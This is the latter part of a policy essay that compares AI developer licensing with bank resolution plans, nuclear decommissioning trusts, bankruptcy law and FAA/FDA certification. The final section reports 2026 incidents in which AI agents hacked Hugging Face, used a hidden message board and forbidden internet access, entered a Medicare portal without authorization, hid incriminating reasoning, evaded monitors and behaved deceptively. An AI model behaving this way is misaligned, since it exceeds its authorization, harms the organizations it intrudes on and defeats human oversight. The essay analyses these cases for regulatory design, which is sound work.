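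The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plans. If both agencies think a weakness could make a plan unworkable, they call it a deficiency, and the bank generally has 90 days to fix it. A lesser weakness is a shortcoming, which the bank can fix in its next plan. GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies* counts 20 deficiencies in plans filed between 2013 and 2023, 18 of them in five American plans from 2015. Wells Fargo did not fix its deficiencies in time, so regulators temporarily barred it from setting up foreign banking units or buying nonbank companies.

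In 2024 regulators found weaknesses in the resolution plans of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, which set out how each bank would be wound down if it failed (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review*, 2024). By May 2026 the banks had fixed them, and the agencies found no deficiencies or shortcomings in the newest plans from the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters*, 2026). This may be because the banks improved or because the agencies became easier to satisfy. No American bank of that size has failed since the rules requiring these plans took effect, so nobody has tested the plans in a real failure.

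The smaller banks that failed in 2023 provide better evidence. Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first plan with the FDIC only three months before it failed. The FDIC had no buyer ready, so it ran the bank itself as a temporary "bridge bank" for just over two weeks, while customers continued to leave. JPMorgan Chase bought First Republic on the day regulators closed it.

FDIC head Travis Hill compares a bridge bank to a melting ice cube. He wants banks to prepare for a quick sale instead of writing long accounts of hypothetical failures. That means having financial records ready for bidders and approving some bidders in advance, according to PwC's *Bank charters and resolution planning* (2025). In June 2026 he proposed lower insurance fees for banks that could show they were ready (ICBA's *FDIC’s Hill previews proposed updates to resolution planning, assessments* (2026)).

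An AI developer might lose value even faster, since its researchers can leave within days and its models soon become outdated. The licensing office should therefore test whether a developer can produce a complete list of its models, copies and agents within 24 hours.

### Money set aside for closing a reactor

Living wills do not guarantee that a company will have money for guards and engineers after it fails. Nuclear regulation handles this better by requiring a reactor's owner to show, before the reactor can operate, how it will pay to dismantle the plant and clean up the site. Many owners build up a trust fund during the reactor's life. They keep the fund separate from their other assets and report on it to the NRC at least every two years.

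FirstEnergy Solutions, which then owned the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, filed for bankruptcy in 2018. Its reactors kept running, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to approve the transfer of their licenses to the reorganized company. The decommissioning trust funds stayed reserved for cleanup. But such funds can be too small, as the NRC found for more than 20 reactors after share prices fell in 2008.

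An AI developer's wind-down fund should hold cash or short-term government bonds, because a crash in technology shares could cause the developer to fail. The fund also needs to be full from the start, because an AI company could fail within a few years of its first large training run, whereas a reactor owner has decades to save for decommissioning.

### What bankruptcy law would do

Unlike a bank, a failing AI developer would go to bankruptcy court to reorganize under Chapter 11 or liquidate under Chapter 7. No federal agency has the power to take it over and run it as the FDIC runs a bridge bank.

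Filing for bankruptcy triggers an automatic stay, which stops most creditors from suing the developer or seizing its property. Suppliers generally cannot end a contract just because the developer has filed, but the developer has to pay for what it uses after filing. Regulators can still enforce health and safety laws during the stay, though not to collect money. A licensing office could therefore order the developer to keep guarding its weights, but the developer might not have the money to comply.

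The Bankruptcy Code also forbids an agency to revoke a license solely because the holder is bankrupt or has not paid a debt that bankruptcy could cancel. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 2003, after the Federal Communications Commission tried to cancel radio licenses that a bankrupt company called NextWave had not finished paying for. An AI office would need a safety reason, such as unguarded weights, to revoke a bankrupt developer's license, unless Congress wrote an exception.

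Bankruptcy judges can let a company sell its assets, usually to the highest bidder. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its assets included the data of about 15 million customers. A court-appointed ombudsman examined the privacy risks before the sale. The law provides no similar official to examine who is buying a dangerous model.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could review a sale to a foreign buyer, and the president could block it. In 2013 the committee let a Chinese company buy most of A123 Systems, a bankrupt American battery maker, while an American company bought A123's government business. But the committee does not check whether an American buyer can protect model weights. A sale of weights without staff or contracts might not count as the purchase of a business, and officials would then have to rely on export controls.

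The trustee who manages a bankrupt company's property for its creditors might also want to abandon assets that cost more to protect than they would sell for. In the 1980s the trustee of Quanta Resources, a waste-oil company, abandoned a contaminated site in New York, removed the guards and shut off the fire-suppression system. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that a trustee cannot abandon property in violation of laws that protect the public from identified hazards. The same principle could protect model weights, but only if Congress or a state first passed a law on how to guard them.

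### A resolution plan for an AI developer

A developer should have to file a wind-down plan before it gets its license. The plan would provide funding, a custodian and a way to vet buyers, none of which bankruptcy law provides.

| Part of the plan | What Lab L would have to do |
|---|---|
| Triggers | Warn the office when cash covers less than 12 months of committed payments; start the wind-down after a missed payment or loss of the license |
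| Custody | Give an approved custodian one of two keys needed to move the weights |
| Shutdown order | Stop new training first, then internal agents, agents in customers' systems and public access; keep monitoring and security running until the end |
| Staff | Reserve 12 months' pay for 300 security, safety and operations employees, with a bonus for staying |
| Critical customers | Serve hospitals, utilities and emergency services for 90 days while they switch to another supplier |
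| Buyers | Keep a list of companies the office has already vetted |
| Deletion | Destroy any weights that no approved buyer takes, including backups and suppliers' copies |

The office should see L's cash forecasts every month, because it cannot rely on lenders to warn it of trouble. Some lenders told Semafor that they had not seen Anthropic's finances in detail when it offered them debt in June 2026 (*Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*).

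L would also have to pay into a trust before training its first frontier model. If each of the 300 employees cost $1.2 million for the year, including the bonus, staffing would come to $360 million. Six months of reduced computing at $200 million a month would add $1.2 billion, and another $140 million could cover lawyers, guards and outside checks. Small developers might find the total of $1.7 billion hard to raise. The office could set a lower figure for a company with fewer customers and less dangerous models.

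The plan should also cover suppliers. Under a take-or-pay contract, a customer pays for computing even if it doesn't use it, so L could still owe the money after the office ordered it to stop training. The October Common Dreams article proposes a government power to pause training that no such contract could override. In a wind-down, L would also need its suppliers to keep the monitoring systems running. Its contracts should require suppliers to do so for as long as the trust pays a price agreed in advance.

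Creditors would dislike the rules on buyers and deletion, which could destroy weights they might otherwise sell. The restrictions should therefore apply before anyone lends money against the weights, so that lenders can account for them when setting terms.

### From a missed payment to a transfer

Suppose L warns the office on 1 March that it has eight months of cash left. L starts compiling the records a buyer would need, and examiners visit more often. Then a competitor releases a better model, L loses customers, and a bank withdraws a credit line. On 1 June L misses a $900 million lease payment.

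L stops its training runs that day, and the custodian takes control of one of the keys. Over the next two days L shuts down its internal agents. The company that leases chips to L declares a default and demands $30 billion. L files under Chapter 11 on 4 June, and the stay prevents the leasing company from removing the chips.

The trust starts paying the 300 employees. L gives agents in customers' systems three days to finish or hand over their work, then cancels the agents' passwords. L closes public access on 20 June but keeps serving hospitals and other critical customers until early September.

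An investment fund with no security staff offers $9 billion for the weights. A licensed developer offers $7 billion and agrees to hire L's security team. Under the license conditions, the fund cannot lawfully take the weights, so the judge approves the developer's bid on 20 July, and creditors receive $2 billion less. Without those conditions, the judge might well have accepted the higher offer. If the developer had been foreign, a full review by the investment committee and the president could have delayed the sale by about three and a half months.

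On 15 August, L and the buyer transfer the encrypted weights while examiners and the custodian watch. L deletes its remaining copies, along with several older models that nobody bought. Outside auditors then find a forgotten copy on a test server, and L deletes that too. The auditors cannot prove that no departing employee took a copy. On 30 September, L surrenders its license, and the trust gives its unspent money to the creditors.

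### Why a rescue may be likelier

Officials might never carry out a developer's wind-down plan. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the US government protected all of its depositors, including those with deposits above the insured limit. Credit Suisse had a resolution plan, but in March 2023 the Swiss government instead arranged for UBS to buy the bank, with public guarantees. Officials would face similar pressure to save an AI company if hospitals and the military relied on its models.

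The Trump administration has said it would not rescue a failing developer. In November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might backstop the financing of chips, David Sacks replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" because other companies would replace any that failed. This argument is more convincing for a developer with several close competitors than for one whose model runs critical systems. The promise would also be harder to keep once a developer was failing.

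Suppliers might step in first to rescue a failing developer. UA.News reports that under a $63 billion deal to lease equipment to Anthropic, Broadcom could have to cover losses of up to about $43 billion if Anthropic stopped paying. Broadcom might find it cheaper to lend Anthropic more money. If the rescue gave Broadcom control of Anthropic, the licensing office should still have to approve it.

A developer could become more likely to fail if its lenders expect the government to rescue it. If they charged it 9% instead of 12% on $100 billion of debt because they expected the government to repay them, the developer would save $3 billion a year, which it could use to take on more computing contracts. The advantage would be greatest for the companies that officials were most afraid to close.

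Congress can make a rescue less attractive to owners and lenders, though it cannot stop a later Congress from paying for one. The law could require shareholders to lose their investment, lenders to take losses and the top executives to leave before any public money was spent. The resolution plan would be useful even if there were a rescue, because negotiating it could take days or weeks, and the trust would pay the security staff in the meantime.

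## How aviation and drug regulation certify both firm and product

The license described so far would let officials shut down a developer without ever having approved one of its models. Aviation and drug regulators certify the product as well as the firm. They also divide certification into several approvals, so a fault they miss in one may show up in another.

### The certificates behind a flight

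Before an airline can carry passengers in a new kind of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to issue four certificates.

| Certificate | Who holds it | What the FAA examines | A fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | The designer | Calculations, ground tests and test flights | A sensor whose failure could cause a crash |
| Production | The manufacturer | The factory's quality system | No record of who removed a part |
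| Airworthiness | The owner of each aircraft | Whether that aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly | Missing bolts |
| Operating | The airline | Managers, training, maintenance and procedures | Skipped inspections |

The type certificate takes the longest. The company proposes a design, agrees with the FAA on tests that would show the design meets federal rules, and runs the tests on prototypes (Salvador, *Certified Safe*, 2024).

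An airline's operating certificate is the closest equivalent to a bank charter. The airline must fill five posts: director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector. Federal rules set qualifications for each, and the airline must tell the FAA within ten days if a post becomes vacant or someone new fills it. The Transportation Department separately judges whether a new airline is fit, based on its managers' competence, its record of obeying the law, and whether it has enough money to start up and fly for three months without revenue.

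Airlines have also needed a safety management system since 2018, which is a set of procedures for finding hazards, judging how likely and serious they are, and checking that the remedies work. If several crews report landing too fast at the same airport, the airline should find out why before a plane runs off the runway. In 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to companies that both design and build aircraft, and gave existing ones until 2027 to comply.

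A failure under one certificate can halt activity under the others. If a design proves unsafe, the FAA can order every airline to stop flying it. If a factory stops following the design, the FAA can refuse airworthiness certificates for new aircraft while the older ones keep flying. An unsafe airline can lose its permission to fly without affecting anyone else's aircraft. After a ValuJet crash killed 110 people in 1996, the airline stopped flying for more than three months, but other airlines kept flying the same model.

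### Approving a medicine and its factory

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar division. A company tests a compound on animals and then on people, first in small trials for safety and later in large ones for effectiveness. Reviewers study the results for 6 to 10 months. Meanwhile, inspectors may visit the factory, and others check that the trials followed the rules and produced reliable data. In *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney (2025) count 2,836 routine trial inspections between 2017 and 2023.

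After approval, the factory must keep following good manufacturing practice, which covers cleanliness, records, testing and staff. The company must also report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning of them. These reports can reveal problems at a factory. BioSpace's *Fresenius Kabi manufacturing plant hit with FDA warning letter after adverse events* describes a case in which patients had apparent fever reactions to an injected heartburn drug. Bacteria had exceeded the limits during production, but the company released the drug because the finished product passed its tests. New tests after the reactions found a problem with bacterial toxins, and the company recalled three batches. The FDA sent the factory a warning letter in September 2026.

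Estimates of how often factories hold up approvals depend on what they count. In 2017 the FDA issued 2,461 complete response letters, which list the problems a company must fix before approval. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, 288 of them, or about 12%, cited only a facility deficiency. The total includes letters about requests to change how a company makes an existing drug. According to IntuitionLabs's summary, a 2014 study of 151 new drugs that failed their first review attributed 15% of the failures to manufacturing or labeling and the rest to doubts about safety or effectiveness.

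Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* gives a much higher figure. It counts every letter that raised such issues, even if the letter also raised other problems, and covers only products that the FDA later approved. Companies can fix a factory more easily than a drug that doesn't work, so this sample probably overstates the share. By contrast, *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* found clinical concerns in every European refusal between 2021 and 2025, and other problems only alongside them.

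Factories matter more for biologics, drugs made with living cells. In an FDA survey of more than 100 letters about biologics, facility deficiencies were the most common problem, and about half of these deficiencies were at contract manufacturers (RAPS's *Convergence*, 2024).

One bad plant can therefore delay several companies' drugs. In the summer of 2025, the FDA inspected a plant in Bloomington, Indiana, that Novo Nordisk had acquired from Catalent. The agency then rejected Scholar Rock's treatment for a muscle-wasting disease over faults at the plant that, the company said, were not specific to its drug (Fierce Pharma's *FDA rejects Scholar Rock's SMA drug*). It also rejected a prefilled syringe of Regeneron's eye drug Eylea HD because of the same plant (Retinal Physician, 2025). Scholar Rock later reapplied without the plant (Fierce Pharma's *Scholar Rock ditches Novo’s legacy Catalent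 plant in FDA refiling*), and Regeneron planned to use another manufacturer.

Regulation of drug factories is slow. The FDA's inspection report for fiscal 2024 gives a median wait of 105.5 days between a reviewer's request and the start of a drug inspection. The warning letters the FDA closed that year had been open for a median of 1,722 days, or nearly five years, though the report covers only a few cases. Routine drug-quality inspections fell from more than 1,300 in fiscal 2019 to 989 in fiscal 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*.

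### The Boeing 737 MAX

A design flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX caused two fatal crashes, and five years later the plane had a dangerous assembly flaw. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

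The FAA approved the MAX in 2017 as a change to the 737, whose type certificate dated from 1967. Under an arrangement called delegation, Boeing employees whom the law allowed to act for the FAA did much of the checking. The government delegates this work because manufacturers have more engineers and know their own designs better. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA eventually delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

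Investigators disagreed about how much delegation was to blame. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough, partly because it received information about the system in fragments. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In 2020, Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew this, but no one told the agency.

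A committee appointed by the transportation secretary was more favorable in January 2020, finding the delegation system effective and doubting that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer. The committee may be right that the FAA could not do all the work itself, but delegation can't work if the people doing the checks keep a catastrophic result from the agency they represent.

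The other certificates did little to catch the mistake. A factory that made no errors would still have built the flawed design as approved. Airlines could not train pilots to deal with MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

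Congress tightened the delegation system in December 2020 but did not end it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and managers may not interfere with the employees' work.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff. Nobody died. The design was sound, but workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair nearby rivets and closed it without four bolts, and Boeing had no record of the work. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and said weak FAA oversight had contributed.

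The FAA grounded the affected aircraft for inspection, which addressed the product. Later that month it capped Boeing's total 737 MAX production at 38 a month. The cap included the smaller MAX 8, which has no such plug, because a factory that loses track of its repairs could make a different mistake on any aircraft. The FAA said it would monitor six measures of the factory's work, such as hours spent on rework, before allowing an increase. It raised the cap to 42 a month in October 2025.

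This is a good example of a sanction on a firm after a failure in one product, but its effect is hard to judge. Boeing built far fewer than 38 a month for most of 2024, partly because of a strike, so for more than a year the limit mainly prevented future growth. It still gave Boeing a much stronger commercial reason to repair its quality system than a small fine would have.

### Design, factory and operator at an AI developer

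A frontier developer does the work of all three aviation businesses.

| In aviation | At an AI developer | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The design | One version of the weights, with its instructions, safeguards and tools | Agents break into other systems to learn how a test is scored |
| The factory | The process that trains, tests and changes each version | A team releases an update without repeating the safety tests |
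| The airline | The service that runs the model, sets agents' permissions and watches for misuse | Nobody reads the alerts |

Suppose Lab L releases an update that makes its agents better at using passwords, and an agent then enters a customer's payroll system without permission. If the model does this in every test, the design is at fault. If L's engineers had found the problem but someone released the wrong version, the fault is in production, and L's other models may have similar errors. If the model was safe with limited permissions but L's operations staff gave it unlimited ones, the operator is at fault.

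With the separate permissions proposed earlier for training models, running agents internally and selling access, the licensing office could respond differently to each case. It could withdraw the update in the first case, cap new releases in the second, and restrict what agents are allowed to do in the third.

### Approval proposals since 2024

*Certified Safe* adapted the FAA's process to AI. A developer would need authorization, based partly on its security, before starting a training run above a high computing threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would design an experiment to test each one. After the model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating how the developer could deploy it and which precautions to maintain.

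Salvador called the FAA's process remarkably successful, noting that American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010. That figure excludes the 346 people who died in the two MAX crashes, because they were flying on foreign airlines. The FAA had approved the MAX's design, so the crashes are important evidence about type certification. A collision near Washington in January 2025 has since killed everyone on an American airliner, though the aircraft's design was not the problem.

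Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, were more skeptical that drug-style approval suits frontier AI. Carpenter is a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. They described approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, and said it works for drugs under favorable conditions: officials can identify the product and its maker, see that testing is taking place, and measure known kinds of harm. They judged that frontier AI met these conditions poorly. They said better tests and experience with other rules might change this, and took no position on whether approval is the best policy even for drugs.

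Both proposals appeared while President Biden's executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Mark and Scher revived the case for approval later that year, but warned that ordinary administrative procedure might be too slow for AI. Amodei's outline and the Sanders–Casar bill have since brought government vetoes over models back into the debate in Congress.

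The Hugging Face attack has also strengthened the case for controls before release, because the model escaped during a test. *Certified Safe* anticipated part of this problem by starting its controls before training and by treating unauthorized internal deployment as a way for developers to evade them. But it relied on experiments after training to decide whether a model was safe, and experiments on a capable agent also need containment.

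### Where the comparison breaks down

**Frontier models are not stable products.** A type certificate can cover thousands of nearly identical aircraft for decades, whereas frontier developers update their models almost weekly. If each update had to wait 105 days for an inspection, developers would have about 15 more ready before the inspection began. Frequent changes make incident reports less useful as evidence, because officials may not know whether a fault in one version exists in the next. Customers can also change a model's behavior by training it further or connecting it to new tools.

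Regulators already separate small changes from large ones. Aircraft makers need only simplified approval for changes with no appreciable effect on safety. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, including one that uses AI, if the maker specifies the changes and the tests they must pass. An AI office could let L correct its model's refusals under such a plan, but require new approval before L gave agents access to new kinds of systems. Someone would still have to decide which changes are small, and the regulator could miss a large one. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know about it.

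FAA guidance generally requires that a failure likely to destroy an airliner be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. No prototype flies long enough to test this directly, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation depends on its assumptions. Boeing, for example, wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct an MCAS failure.

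AI developers can't do the equivalent calculation because a model has no separate parts with known failure rates, so they have to count failures in tests. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 tasks, L would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. That result would apply only to tasks like those tested, and attackers look for different ones. Carpenter and Ezell add that a model might learn to behave well during tests and differently in use. An office could still refuse a model that failed, but it should not treat a pass as equivalent to an aircraft's type certificate.

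Aviation and drug regulators can get evidence from people other than the manufacturer. Airlines know things about an aircraft that its maker might prefer to keep quiet, and they must report certain failures to the FAA. Doctors can report side effects to the FDA without asking the drug company. A frontier model has no separate operator, so most evidence about its behavior is in the developer's own logs. A drug company can also move production to another plant, as Scholar Rock did, but a developer can't easily hand its training to someone else while it repairs its process.

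Some AI models have operators separate from their developers, such as the cloud companies that sell access to Claude. Amazon's chief executive warned the government about Fable 5 in June 2026, much as an airline might report a defect, though Amazon also competes with Anthropic and owns part of it. An AI law could require such sellers, and large customers, to report serious incidents directly to the licensing office and send the developer a copy so that it can dispute the report.

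## What firm licensing and model approval each miss

Licensing an AI developer and approving its models catch different faults, just as an airline's operating certificate and an aircraft's type certificate do. The table compares licensing with model approval, assuming that approval means a review before release.

| Route to harm | Firm-level license | Per-model approval |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Examiners can test security at any time | Usually too late for a model still in training |
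| Risky research before any release | Examiners can see it and stop it | No one has applied for approval yet |
| Internal deployment | Examiners can limit it | Outside the law unless internal use counts as release |
| Many small changes | Examiners check how the developer handles changes | Each change needs a new application or an exemption |
| Several models working together | Examiners can test the whole system | Each model may pass alone |
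| Stolen algorithmic ideas | Vetting of staff and limits on access | There is no model to review |
| Insider sabotage | Vetting, monitoring and private interviews | Tests may find a damaged model, but not who damaged it |
| Dangerous capability in a well-run firm's new model | Easy to miss if the firm's own tests miss it | Independent tests may find it |
| Model from a company below the threshold | No power over the company | Covered, if the law reaches small models |
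| Copy trained on another model's outputs | The original developer can watch for copying, but a small copier needs no license | Covered, if the copy itself needs approval |
| Weights passed to an unlicensed user | The seller breaches its license, but the user may be out of reach | The law can forbid anyone to run an unapproved model |

Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example of two models that are more dangerous together. One is a capable agent with no secret knowledge of how to make biological weapons. The other is much weaker but has that knowledge. A reviewer might reasonably pass both, but the agent could consult the weaker model once both were running in the same company.

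Small changes are hard to handle under model approval because the law has to define what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability it has found. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to add such a capability, whether it called the change a release, an update or an experiment. Officials would still have to judge which capabilities are major, but they would not have to decide whether a changed model is a new one.

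Algorithmic ideas are the hardest to protect through rules about products. Mark and Scher propose pairing model approval with a power to classify AI research, like the Atomic Energy Act's power over nuclear research. They expect courts to presume such a power unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that foreign competitors could also learn what to look for from a public rule describing which algorithms are dangerous. A license avoids much of this difficulty by controlling who inside the company can read its research.

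Model approval does better in the last three rows only if its trigger is low enough. A company could buy millions of answers from a frontier model and train a cheaper model on them, spending far less than $1 billion and using far fewer than 10^26 operations. An approval law that starts at 10^26 operations would miss the cheaper model, as would a license.

### The case against compute triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan start from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added a minimum cost of $100 million. Most supporters treated the compute threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4, and nobody had shown that models above it were especially likely to be dangerous.

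That year OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering, which was better than its competitors at mathematics and coding. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many frontier models in those subjects, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill almost certainly would not have covered it.

A rough calculation supports them. Microsoft researchers put o1-mini at 100 billion parameters, though Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this figure may be wrong. Leading models of the time seem to have trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so o1-mini would have needed 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. This leaves out the reinforcement learning that taught it to reason, but that would have had to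 use about ten times as much computing as the rest of training to reach the threshold.

Reasoning models also perform better when they use more compute per answer. A developer can give a model a hundred times as much compute for each answer, or run hundreds of small models in parallel on one task, and neither counts toward a threshold based on training compute.

Even the training total is hard to measure. Suppose Lab L uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the run that produces its model, 1.5 × 10^25 on failed attempts it had to restart, and 10^25 on generating artificial training data. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, just above the threshold, but L can get below it by leaving out either of the last two. If the model keeps learning after release, someone must decide whether to count the computing it uses while serving customers. States could answer these questions differently, and officials would have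 to audit training runs to catch companies that chose whichever count kept them below the threshold.

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold starts to cover ordinary companies, and updating it may be slow. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations for government testing before release. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but only Congress could put it into effect (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

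Legislators could avoid these problems by regulating only models that are demonstrably dangerous, but a developer might then escape the law by not looking for dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this as a perverse incentive and would use a company's spending as the trigger for regulation instead.

### The case for keeping them

Defenders of compute thresholds, including Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler in 2024, reply that a threshold only has to identify models worth testing. No one can test a model before it exists, but a developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will use, and officials can compare that estimate with the developer's chips and electricity. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses the time spent testing it.

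Caputo thinks reasoning models have seriously weakened compute thresholds but agrees that the thresholds had real advantages. Models used to become more capable fairly predictably as developers used more computing power, so governments could prepare for future models. The thresholds also applied to a few rich companies and not to users.

A law can also cover models below its compute threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the European Commission can designate other models too. In January 2025, before the Act's rules for these models took effect, Caputo predicted that the threshold would matter more in practice than the law suggests, because an office with few staff has to decide where to look.

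The reply is convincing if compute is one of several triggers, but not if a law uses compute alone, because o1-mini would have fallen below the threshold and gone unexamined. A spending trigger would have covered o1-mini because OpenAI made it, but it would miss a small, efficient developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek said in 2024 that the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. By the same formula, that run used roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. If a model that cheap became dangerous, both kinds of trigger would probably miss it.

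Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this objection. They think that if dangerous capabilities spread to many companies, rules for the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

Their argument concerns only whom the law should cover, so a law can cover a company because of its spending and still require it to test every model. A law can also cover a company because it trained one large model, and then supervise everything the company does. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework combines both kinds of trigger. According to Baker Botts, a covered developer would have to train very large models and also have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion.

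### Four events of 2026 under each regime

The judgments below are counterfactual and assume a competent licensing office with continuous access to OpenAI's records, and a competent reviewer whose only power is to approve or block each model before release.

The Hugging Face breach is the clearest case for supervising the firm. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never intended to release. A reviewer who approves models before release would not have received it, whatever the compute threshold.

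A licensing office could have seen several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the hidden message board and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with the server crash in July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced an alert on 27 June to agents using the board to move through the network. An office that received all these records might have connected them and kept the hacking tests from restarting, or it might have accepted the on-call staff's view that the tests could continue.

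A reviewer might have found a different warning in GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack. In response to the attack, OpenAI built tests from the hardest hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of the tests. But a reviewer would have needed unusual foresight to run such tests before the attack.

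The office would also have had more freedom to investigate. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May and June fell outside those dates.

The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was also an experimental OpenAI model. If OpenAI knew of the intrusion early, a reporting deadline in its license could have shortened the delay in reporting it by weeks. If OpenAI did not know, the deadline alone would not have helped, but the office could have ordered a search of the company's logs right after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since conducted its own review and, as a result, notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier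 AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). A model reviewer could have done little, because the model was not up for release and the company is responsible for telling victims about intrusions.

A model reviewer would have been most useful for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later.

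OpenAI had evidence for its decision. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra also never went after the tempting targets that Sol had attacked. Separate safeguards would catch some of the requests Astra did not refuse, and only a small group of testers would initially have access to its advanced hacking abilities.

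OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra was better at staying within its authorization, though the two organizations used different tests.

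A reviewer who ran both sets of tests in August could have withheld approval until OpenAI explained the difference. That might have led to a longer delay, or to the same restricted release with better evidence behind it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. They may have judged well, but they didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

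A licensing office would have asked other questions about Astra, starting with whether OpenAI could contain it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), much of OpenAI's work was still paused in mid-August while engineers secured its systems. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered, which gives OpenAI a lasting reason to reduce the monitoring. The office could have required outsiders to test the new controls before OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

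Later events suggest such a check would have been worthwhile. OpenAI expected its staff to pause suspicious activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. When an agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September, an alert came 15 minutes later, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours, Mint reports. In October METR and Redwood said they had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

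OpenAI itself found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved the release, so either regime would mainly have confirmed its decision. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, besides exceeding its authorization, the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor. A reviewer with those results would probably have refused to approve the model, and the refusal would have been binding even if OpenAI's managers had wanted to release it.

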